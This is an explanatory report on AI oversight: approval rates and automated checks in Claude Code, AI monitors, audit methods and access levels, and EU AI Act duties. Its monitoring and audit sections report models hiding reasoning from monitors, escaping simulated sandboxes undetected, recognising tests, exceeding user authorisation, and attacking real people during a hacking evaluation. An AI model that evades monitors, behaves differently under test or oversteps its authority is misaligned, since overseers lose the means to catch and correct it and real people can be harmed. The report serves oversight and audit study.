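AI agents make the shortage of time much worse. Claude Code originally required the user's approval before it ran a command or changed a file. A developer could face dozens or hundreds of these requests in a day, often while concentrating on something else. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of requests, and by August 2026 the rate was 97%.

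As with the Spanish police officers and their algorithm, a high rate of agreement does not prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. To test for carelessness directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but did not know what it measured.

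Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. This decline is a reason to ask people less often, although testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

Anthropic gave the same commands to an automated check, an AI model that reviews each action before the agent takes it. The check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only 6 that the check had allowed, so adding a human approver would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943.

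| Who reviewed the planted command | Blocked | Share of 1,053 |
|---|---|---|
| Human testers | 143 | 13.6% |
| Automated check | 937 | 89.0% |
| Either one | 943 | 89.6% |

Anthropic sells the product and had reasons to want this result. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where a deleted database would not have harmed them, and people may take more care with their own projects. But the gap is so large that more careful users would probably only narrow it. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and another AI model graded the harm.

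Many users had stopped approving each step. By June 2026, about half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let certain commands run without approval, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off. An earlier Anthropic study, reported by the technology news site The Decoder, found that new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from approving each action (being "in the loop") to monitoring the agent and intervening when they saw a need (being "on the loop"), but it is unclear whether they interrupted at the right moments.

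In August 2026 Anthropic began making the automated check the default for most individual and team subscribers. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, agreed that constant approval requests do not produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that the check would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

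The check did somewhat worse on real mistakes. Anthropic's engineers collected 52 cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user had authorised, and an early version of the check missed 17% of them. In most of the misses they examined, it had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. The check raised false alarms on 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. The engineers wrote that it should not replace careful human review where the stakes are high. One user in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* leaves routine coding to the check and approves by hand anything that affects other teams.

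### AI monitors and the problem of seeing what an agent does

The automated check is an example of an AI monitor. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that organisations now typically use one advanced AI model to watch another. The monitor reads the agent's actions and the reasoning the agent writes while planning them. If something looks wrong, it can block the action or call in a person. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well one can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

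AI systems are becoming harder to monitor. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews in *Loss of Oversight* and expected the means of overseeing AI to erode without effective intervention. AISI then tracked this in its pre-release tests of new models. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

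Models can now solve harder problems without writing down any reasoning for a monitor to read. According to AISI figures reported by the Chinese technology news outlet 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could do this with mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model that AISI tested could do it with problems that would take the student about 6 minutes.

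Recent models are also better at leaving things out of their written reasoning when a tester instructs them to. This reverses a result from March 2026, when OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented models' inability to do this as a safeguard. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) had concluded from experiments on how companies build and train models that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

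AISI also asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an agent can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. Recent models escaped undetected more often than earlier ones, but the monitor still caught nearly all attempts that required the most complicated actions.

Researchers told the models what to do in these tests, and AISI has no figures on how often models hide their reasoning in ordinary use. It is also still hard for models to keep something out of their reasoning when that reasoning runs to tens of thousands of words. AISI considers monitoring useful, especially against misconduct that is hard to conceal or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

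When a person supervises agents through a monitor, the decline affects the first step of oversight, because the supervisor sees mainly what the monitor passes on and cannot notice or correct actions that never reach them. More staff or more time per case would not solve this. AISI uses "oversight" in a wider sense that includes audits before release and investigations after an incident, and *Loss of Oversight* warns that both may become harder too.

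## How an AI audit works and what its verdict covers

### The steps of an audit

An audit of the benefits agency starts with a definition of failure. An auditor can check whether more than 1% of the screening system's decisions were wrong under the benefit rules, but cannot measure whether the system is "fair". Whoever chooses these criteria strongly influences the verdict. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which governs the yearly audits of large online platforms, has auditors base their criteria on the benchmarks that each platform uses to monitor its own compliance. If a platform meets its benchmarks but the auditor has doubts about them, the verdict is "positive with comments", so a platform with easy benchmarks could still pass.

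The auditor and the agency then agree on which version of the system, which months and which decisions the audit will cover. An audit of refusals alone would miss applications that the system wrongly granted.

Before signing a contract, the agency should check that the auditor is independent. Under the Commission's regulation, a platform must consider whether the audit firm has sold it related services, such as consultancy, staff training or software development. A firm that helped write the agency's screening rules would be judging its own work. The firm that audits a platform's financial accounts can still apply.

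Next, the auditor gathers evidence by reading internal documents, checking a sample of decisions, interviewing caseworkers and perhaps submitting invented applications. A platform under the Commission's regulation must give its auditor the data, test systems and staff time the audit needs, and must not influence the choice of methods. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, adds that auditors should count a refusal of access without a good reason against the company, as financial auditors do.

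The auditor's verdict on a platform has a separate conclusion for each legal obligation, which can be positive, positive with comments or negative. If the platform broke a rule for only part of the year, the auditor should say so in the report.

Brundage and colleagues would let a company correct factual errors before publication, but not influence the conclusions. The full report would go to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to a regulator, while the public might get a summary or redacted version. The company then has to decide what to change. Platforms set out these decisions in an "audit implementation report", which the next auditor can compare with what the platforms did.

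### Who conducts the audit and what they examine

Internal auditors can see almost everything, but their managers may not want to hear bad news. Outside auditors working under an agreement see what it allows. Uninvited auditors, such as the ProPublica journalists who examined COMPAS, can publish without anyone's approval, but they usually have to work from a system's outputs and public records.

An agreement can also affect the wording of the results. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, assessed how well the model could do AI research. METR received no payment. It drafted a summary, Anthropic was able to review and edit the text, and METR signed off on the final version. METR disclosed all of this at the top of the page.

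Audits also differ in what they examine. Suppose the benefits agency's software runs on a language model from another company. An audit of the model would test what it can do and how it tends to behave. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* uses "audit" mainly to mean checking models for worrying tendencies before deployment. An audit of the application would test the whole screening system, including the payroll data it uses and the software company's instructions to the model. An audit of the organisation would look at the agency's staffing, training and complaints procedure.

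A good result at one level reveals little about the others. The model might read payslips perfectly while the application counts an insurance payout as monthly income. The application might work well at an agency with nine caseworkers and badly at one with two. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to treat a part as if it represented the whole, and describe four ways in which auditors of AI developers can make this mistake:

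- The auditor examines the best-known product, while the company runs a riskier model internally.
- The auditor tests one configuration, but customers use another with different filters or tools.
- Each component is safe alone, but the combination is not.
- The public product is secure, but thieves can steal the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) and run it without safeguards.

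For these reasons, they want auditors to examine the company as a whole, although this takes longer and requires access to more secrets.

### How much an auditor needs to see

Raji and colleagues had already named auditors' level of access as a general limitation of algorithmic audits. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, set out in detail why auditors need to see more than a system's outputs. They distinguish several kinds of access:

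- With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs to the system and read its outputs.
- With grey-box access, the auditor also sees some of the system's inner workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words.
- With white-box access, the auditor can inspect all of the system's inner workings and fine-tune it, meaning train it further.
- With outside-the-box access, the auditor sees how the developer built and deployed the system, including its code, training data, documentation and internal test results.

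Casper and colleagues give several reasons why an audit needs more than a model's outputs. There are too many possible inputs to try, so an auditor must guess which ones matter. The auditor also can't tell whether a safe answer came from the model or from a filter placed over it. A developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw. White-box access lets auditors search for failures more efficiently and use fine-tuning to look for dangerous abilities that the model does not normally show. But it does not reveal the training data or the developer's methods, so a thorough auditor needs outside-the-box access too.

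At the benefits agency, an auditor with black-box access could submit 500 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and count how often the results differ. The count would be strong evidence about sex discrimination, but it would not explain why the system refuses people who have received an insurance payout. The auditor might find that reason in a few minutes by reading the document that defines "income" for the software. Even complete access to the model would not show how many caseworkers were on duty.

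*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gives more weight to outputs and argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, because such access provides concrete evidence of how a particular system behaves. The same method works on any type of system and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The paper leaves open when auditors need deeper access, so it is compatible with the argument of Casper and colleagues and differs mostly in emphasis.

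*Frontier AI Auditing* found that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. For its September 2026 evaluation of Mythos 5.2, METR could query the model directly and had some information from Anthropic, including answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. METR had much more internal information for a later assessment of AI research at Anthropic, and it refers readers who want a broader understanding to that assessment.

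Developers have good reason to be cautious, since a leak could expose trade secrets or the model itself. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on company premises or on monitored devices, and run their tests in a secure environment where the developer cannot watch. Anthropic and AISI have tested software for such an environment, but as of January 2026 they had used it only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

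### What 300 correct decisions prove

The benefits agency's system makes 120,000 decisions a year, far too many for an auditor to check. Suppose the auditor picks 300 at random, compares each with the applicant's records and finds no errors.

If the true error rate is p, the chance of drawing 300 correct decisions is (1 − p)^300. For an error rate of 1%, this is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. In other words, if 1% or more of the decisions were wrong, a sample of this size would contain at least one error about 95% of the time. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below about 1%. (As a shortcut, statisticians divide 3 by the size of the sample.)

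Now suppose that 240 of the year's applicants had received a one-off insurance payout, and the system wrongly refused every one of them but made no other mistakes. The overall error rate is 0.2%, so the auditor's statement is true. The chance that the sample includes none of the 240 is 0.998^300, or about 55%, so the auditor will more likely than not find no errors, even though the system wrongly refused everyone in the group. To have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, the auditor would need to check about 1,500 decisions.

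Drawing a separate sample of people with insurance payouts would take much less work, because even ten files would reveal the fault. But the auditor first has to suspect a problem with how these applicants are handled. The caseworkers' override log could help if it records that they keep correcting the same mistake.

The 1% figure also holds only if the auditor recognises every error. An auditor who notices half of them could claim only that the error rate is below about 2%. If the agency chooses the 300 files itself, the calculation does not apply.

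### What "reasonable assurance" promises

Sampling gives an auditor confidence in one number, but the whole verdict also depends on documents, interviews and judgement, so auditors express their confidence in it as a level of assurance. The European Commission requires "reasonable assurance" for platform audits, which means a high but not absolute level of confidence that the audit has not missed any misstatements, such as omissions, misrepresentations or errors. The definition doesn't set a percentage, and reasonable assurance doesn't guarantee that the platform is harmless or will continue to comply.

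To reach this level, auditors estimate the risk that their own verdict is wrong. Under the Commission's regulation, they consider three components: inherent risk, control risk and detection risk. In financial auditing, these are the chance that something goes wrong, the chance that the organisation's own controls fail to catch it, and the chance that the auditor misses it too. Financial auditors often multiply the three together.

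For example, suppose the auditor puts the inherent risk of a serious fault at the benefits agency at 40%, and the chance that the caseworkers miss it at 50%. That leaves a 20% chance of a serious fault that nobody at the agency has caught. To keep the risk of a wrong verdict to 5%, the auditor needs tests that would miss such a fault no more than a quarter of the time. If the caseworkers were better at catching faults, the auditor could test less. The percentages are judgements rather than measurements, so the result is less precise than it looks.

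Other industries also use "limited assurance", in which auditors do less work and claim less confidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for developers of the most advanced models. The cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to the model, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
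| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal documents, interviews across several departments | Negligence; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Collusion; tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
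| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including quite small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count METR's review of an earlier Anthropic risk report among the first AAL-1 audits, but acknowledge that some other professions would not call work at this level an audit. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought heavy investment might make them possible in 2027. They intend AAL-4 for purposes such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

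At both levels recommended for now, the auditor assumes the company is not actively deceiving anyone. Readers of the verdict may not realise this. Financial auditors have long faced an "expectations gap" because the public thinks an audit guarantees that there is no fraud, while auditors promise less. A company that advertises a favourable AAL-1 verdict without explaining the level would create the same misunderstanding.

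### Systems that change after the audit

If the agency's software supplier installs a new model in June, the spring audit no longer describes the system in use. A verdict on an advanced AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. Publication also takes time. METR dated its observations on Mythos 5.2 to September 23 and published them on November 9, almost seven weeks later.

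Brundage and colleagues propose more frequent checks for things that change faster. Auditors might review a company's management and safety culture once or twice a year, review a new model when the company releases it, and use software to watch continuously for changes in how the product behaves. Each verdict would list the conditions it depends on and lapse when they no longer hold. These measures would help, but they would also make auditing more expensive and more like human oversight, although auditors would lack the power to stop the system.

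### Auditors who depend on their clients

An auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to avoid upsetting it. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites Enron and Wirecard, two companies that collapsed in accounting scandals, as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. It recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties and that people wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. At AAL-3, the audited company could not pay for the audit itself.

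METR worked unpaid, but an evaluator in its position still depends on the developer for permission to test the next model before release. A legal right of access, like the one platform auditors have in the EU, would address this dependence more directly than changing who pays.

### Missing standards and empty procedures

AI auditors often have to invent their own methods. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the US advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), says that tests that reliably measure what assessors want to measure are still notoriously hard to build, and that there is little agreement on the key risks. Bramwell's column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) complains that the state's new law describes "a profession that does not exist".

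Legislators could reply that demand for auditors has to come first, as it did in finance with the British law of 1844. Brundage and colleagues want to speed up the process by accrediting auditors and creating a body to inspect their work, as the US does for financial auditors. Until something like this exists, two firms could examine the same AI system and reach different verdicts without either breaking a rule.

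Standards can also make audits worse. The accounting scholar Michael Power argued this in *The Audit Society* (1997), which describes the spread of auditing from company accounts to British hospitals, schools and universities. It is hard to verify whether a school teaches well, so auditors tended to check whether it had a system for managing teaching quality. Schools and hospitals then put effort into records that would satisfy an auditor. Power called such audits "rituals of verification" because they could reassure the public without revealing much about the work.

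The benefits agency could easily hold an audit of this kind. The auditor confirms that a caseworker signed every refusal, that every caseworker has a training certificate and that the agency has a written oversight policy. All of this is true, but each caseworker still has only 3.6 minutes per file. Brundage and colleagues accept that financial auditing suffers from a focus on procedure and take penetration testing, in which security experts try to break into a system, as a better model. At the agency, this would mean testing the caseworkers with planted errors. Procedural checks are still worth doing, because an agency with no oversight policy probably has bigger problems, but they shouldn't be the only basis for a verdict on whether the oversight works.

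### Models that suspect a test

Audit tests rely on the assumption that a system will behave the same way in ordinary use, which is no longer safe to assume for the most advanced models. According to AISI findings from December 2026, reported by 凤凰网科技, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one pre-release test. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, an auditor could see thousands of good responses and learn little about how it will behave with customers.

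A model can consider whether it is in a test and then act as it would have anyway, so the 96% figure doesn't show that the model changed its behaviour. Anthropic tried to get closer to measuring such changes by having an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state review transcripts of automated tests. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that awareness of being tested appeared to influence a specific choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

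These figures come from a critique on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). Cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, a reader cannot tell how far to discount the good results.

Bad results are easier to interpret. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking ability, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends that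 evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation, because the model may be wrong.

Test awareness is another reason for auditors to have deeper access. An auditor who sees only outputs cannot tell whether a model has recognised a test, while Anthropic's investigators could at least look for signs of this in the model's internal state. An auditor with company records could also compare the model's behaviour in tests with logs of its ordinary use. Test awareness does not affect every AI system. If the benefits agency's software only applies a fixed formula to income and household size, it will treat an auditor's invented application the same as a real one.

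## What the EU AI Act requires of each

Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it, and the deployer must assign people to do so. The Act requires much less auditing. Most providers assess their own systems before sale, and an outside auditor makes periodic visits only if a notified body (an outside organisation that a member state has approved for this work) takes part in the assessment. The Act does not require anyone to audit the overseers. None of these duties applies before December 2027.

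An AI system can be high-risk because of its use. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, lists the areas in Annex III of the Act: employment, education, policing, migration, the courts, biometrics, critical infrastructure and essential services, whether public or private. The benefits agency's screening system and an employer's hiring tool both fall within these areas. AI is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that needs an outside assessment under EU product law.

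An exemption applies to Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the whole Act, a provider that relies on this exemption must document its reasons and register the system. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, which means automatically evaluating them using their personal data.

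### What the provider must build

Under Article 14, the provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Either way, as the European Commission's online text of the article sets out, the system must enable its overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies
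- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene while it is running, or stop it safely

This list covers most of what the benefits agency's caseworker needs to stop a wrong refusal, but it does not include time. A system could support all five abilities even at an agency whose caseworkers have only 3.6 minutes per file.

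Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, a warning did not stop the biased AI from influencing professionals' choices.

Article 13 requires the provider to describe its oversight measures in the instructions for use, along with the system's expected accuracy and the known circumstances in which it could endanger people's health, safety or rights.

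Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other traits with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

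### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties. The deployer must use the system according to its instructions, assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", and monitor how the system works. If it has reason to think the system may endanger people's health, safety or rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, and suspend use. For example, if caseworkers report that the system keeps refusing people with insurance payouts, and the fault amounts to such a risk, the agency must take these steps as well as correcting the individual files.

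Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs that are under their control for at least six months. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Any deployer that uses an Annex III system to make or support decisions about people must inform those people.

Article 26 lets deployers decide how to organise their own staff when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. If the software company's instructions told the benefits agency to allow 15 minutes for each refusal, the agency would have to do so, and would need eight or nine caseworkers. If the instructions only recommended "appropriate review", the agency could argue that two caseworkers were enough. The company has a commercial reason to prefer the vaguer wording, because a product that needs more caseworkers is harder to sell.

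Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. It covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of certain credit and insurance systems. The benefits agency would have to describe who might be harmed, how it will carry out human oversight and what it will do if something goes wrong, and then send the results to the market surveillance authority. This assessment comes closer than any of the Act's other paperwork to an examination of the deployer's oversight. But the agency writes it itself, and Article 27 does not require anyone outside the agency to check that the caseworkers it describes are in place.

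### Where audits enter

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, it must pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's design requirements, including Article 14. Article 43 determines who carries out the assessment.

| Type of system | Who assesses it | Periodic outside audits |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III systems other than biometrics, such as hiring tools | The provider | No |
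| Biometric systems that fully follow harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | Only if a notified body is involved |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body | Yes |
| AI in products such as medical devices | Depends on the law for that product | Yes, if a notified body is involved |

If police, immigration or asylum authorities are going to use a biometric system, the market surveillance authority takes the place of the notified body.

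A provider that assesses its own system follows the internal control procedure in *Annex VI* (artificialintelligenceact.eu). It checks the system's technical documentation and its own quality management system, the written policies and procedures that Article 17 requires for work such as design, testing and data management. If everything conforms, the provider signs a declaration of conformity, which it must keep for ten years, and adds the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements. This resembles a first-party audit, but nobody independent of the development team has to take part.

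A provider that uses a notified body follows the European Commission's *Annex VII*. The notified body first decides whether the provider's quality management system satisfies Article 17. It then examines the technical documentation and can demand more evidence or further tests. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must run its own. If the AI system conforms, the notified body issues a certificate valid for up to four years for Annex III systems and up to five for AI in products. It must also assess later changes that could affect the system's compliance.

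The notified body then carries out periodic audits to check that the provider still maintains and applies its quality management system, and sends the provider a report after each one. It may test the certified AI system again during these audits but does not have to. Annex VII sets no interval between audits.

Under Annex VII, notified bodies can have full access to the training and testing data where their task requires it. They can inspect the trained model only as a last resort, after all other reasonable means of checking conformity have proved insufficient. Casper and colleagues argued that auditors need access to the model for a rigorous audit, but an assessor who inspected it from the start would go beyond what the annex allows.

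The Commission can extend all or part of the notified-body procedure to other Annex III systems without new legislation, although the European Parliament or the Council can object. Hiring tools and benefits software could therefore need outside audits later. When deciding whether to extend the procedure, the Commission has to consider how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

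### Why the auditor does not watch the caseworkers

The Act treats an AI system as a product, and EU product law requires most checks before sale, when there may be no deployer to examine. A notified body can look at a prototype of the caseworker's screen and try the stop button, but it cannot observe caseworkers the agency has not yet hired. After the sale, a single provider might have 500 customers, each with its own staff and workload.

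The audit criteria also apply only to the provider. Article 17 lists what a provider must organise, while Article 26 requires the deployer to assign competent overseers. Annex VII gives auditors access to the premises where the provider designs, develops and tests its systems, but not to the benefits office. The provider receives the report and can improve the screen or the instructions, but it has no authority over the agency's staffing.

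An auditor might still learn something about the caseworkers indirectly, because the provider's quality management system has to include procedures for monitoring products after sale. If the agency had told the provider that caseworkers were overriding one refusal in ten, an auditor could ask what the provider did about it. But if the caseworkers were signing everything without reading it, the provider's records would show hardly any overrides, and the auditor could mistake this for good performance.

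This division lets one examination of the provider prevent the same design fault at all 500 customers. But the examination doesn't cover the time, incentives and instructions that overseers get from their own employer, which is where earlier evidence suggests that oversight often fails.

### Logs, monitoring, incident reports and inspections

Several other duties in the Act partly fill this gap. Like oversight, they are based on what happens while the system is in use, but the changes they lead to mostly come afterwards, as with an audit.

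Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system is working. For remote biometric identification, they must also show when someone used the system, which database it searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, Article 12 does not specifically require a record of who reviewed an output or whether they overrode it.

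Six months of logs may not be enough for a yearly audit. If an auditor arrives at the benefits agency on 1 April to examine the previous calendar year, and the agency deletes its logs after six months, the logs from January to September will be gone. The Act requires a longer period where the system's purpose makes one necessary, so the agency might have to keep those logs, but six months is the only period it specifies.

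Article 72 also requires providers to carry out post-market monitoring. They must collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime, and use it to judge whether the systems still comply. This can reveal patterns that no single deployer would notice. If 40 agencies each reversed a few refusals involving insurance payouts, only the software company could see that they all had the same problem. However, Article 72 says only that deployers "may" provide such data, so the company might need a contract to get it.

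A serious incident triggers faster reporting. The term covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It also covers breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by a hiring tool could count. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, an article by the law firm CMS, lists the provider's reporting deadlines as two days for critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen days for other cases.

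The market surveillance authority can examine both the provider and the deployer. It can ask the provider for documents and logs, and deployers must cooperate with it. Unlike a notified body, it could therefore ask the benefits agency how many minutes each caseworker has per file. But it does not have to visit every deployer, and it may never examine an agency whose caseworkers notice nothing wrong.

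### What changed in July 2026

These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. It did not change the text of Articles 12, 14 and 26 or Annexes VI and VII. Formally, it deferred only the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the requirements and duties attached to them. Articles 43 and 72 kept their earlier date, but they apply to high-risk systems, so they should have little practical effect until the classification rules apply.

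Older systems may stay exempt for longer. If a provider lawfully sells at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk rules, unless the design changes significantly. The exemption also covers deployers. An employer could therefore buy a hiring tool in 2029 and owe none of the Article 26 duties, because the tool first went on sale in November 2027 and its design has not changed significantly since. Many systems will probably lose the exemption early because software companies update their products often, but the exemption gives providers a reason to avoid describing an update as significant.

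Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest, whether or not they have changed. The benefits agency in the running example already has its software, so it and its supplier may have until then.

The amendments also changed several rules on who checks what:

- For AI in products, the assessment now includes the provider's quality management system, with the periodic audits of Annex VII. Manufacturers that product law allows to assess themselves can still do so, if they follow harmonised standards or equivalent Commission specifications for all the Act's design requirements.
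- Notified bodies that already work under product law can assess high-risk AI in those products if they meet certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.
- AI in machinery moves out of the Act's main regime. The Commission must write matching requirements into the machinery rules, and these have to apply by 2 August 2028.
- Providers and deployers no longer have to ensure that their staff have a sufficient level of AI literacy, only to take measures that support it. Article 26 still requires overseers of high-risk systems to be competent and trained.
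- The Commission's AI Office now supervises many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It can inspect premises and appoint independent auditors to help it.

*Chapter IX* on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows that the original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for post-market monitoring plans by 2 February 2026. The amended version calls instead for guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties apply.

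### Can standards define "effective"?

Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system, but neither the article nor the Act's definitions explain what "effectively" means. Critics can argue that this makes the central duty almost meaningless, because the Act does not specify, for example, how many wrong refusals a caseworker should be able to catch. A provider could claim to comply by citing a working override button and a paragraph on automation bias.

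Article 9 of the Act requires providers to test high-risk systems for compliance with all the design requirements, including the human oversight requirement in Article 14, using "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". On a natural reading, the provider should set a measurable target for oversight before it tests the system. For example, the target might be that trained reviewers find at least 70 of 100 planted errors when given 15 minutes per file. But the provider would choose the target, and could choose one that is easy to meet.

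Defenders of the Act can reply that harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, will fill in the details. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. Authorities can still question and rebut this presumption, but as CMS explains, it shifts the burden of proof in the provider's favour. Standards can also be more specific than a statute that has to cover both benefits software and lift doors, and the standards bodies can revise them as the evidence improves.

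CMS identifies two relevant draft standards, prEN 18229, whose first part covers Articles 12 to 14, including human oversight, and prEN 18286, which covers quality management. prEN 18286 was the first of the AI Act standards to reach public consultation, which ran from 30 October to 27 December 2025. It would require providers to turn legal requirements, including human oversight, into verifiable design requirements, and to test the system against acceptance criteria with written evidence. An auditor could then check the system against specific criteria and review the evidence.

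The harmonised standards are late, which the European Union gave as one of its reasons for postponing the high-risk rules in July 2026. The delay affects providers unequally because a biometric provider with no harmonised standard or Commission specification to follow has to use a notified body, while a hiring-tool provider assesses itself with or without them.

The Commission must also publish guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, which include Article 14, and, since the amendments, Article 26. The Act sets no deadline for this part of the guidelines. Separate guidelines on combining the AI Act with product law are due by 1 August 2027.

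The reply is convincing for the provider's half of oversight. A standard can specify what a screen must show, how to test whether people notice errors and what counts as a pass. The reply is much weaker for the deployer's half, since prEN 18229 covers duties that bind providers. Guidelines on Article 26 could specify how much time and training overseers need, but they would not be binding. Technical experts would also have to decide how many wrong refusals are acceptable, which is partly a political question. If they avoided that question by listing only documents and interface features, a provider could follow the standard without showing that anyone catches errors.

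### A hiring tool

Suppose a software company launches a tool in January 2028 that ranks job applicants, and an employer uses it to screen 10,000 applications a month. Employment is an Annex III area, and ranking applicants by their personal data is profiling, so the company cannot use the exemption for low-risk systems.

The company designs the tool so that recruiters can see which parts of an application lowered its rank, move an applicant up or down, and stop the ranking altogether. It tests the tool, writes the instructions and the technical documentation, and carries out the conformity assessment itself. It then signs the declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database. No outsider has to examine the tool at any stage, and the Act requires no periodic audit.

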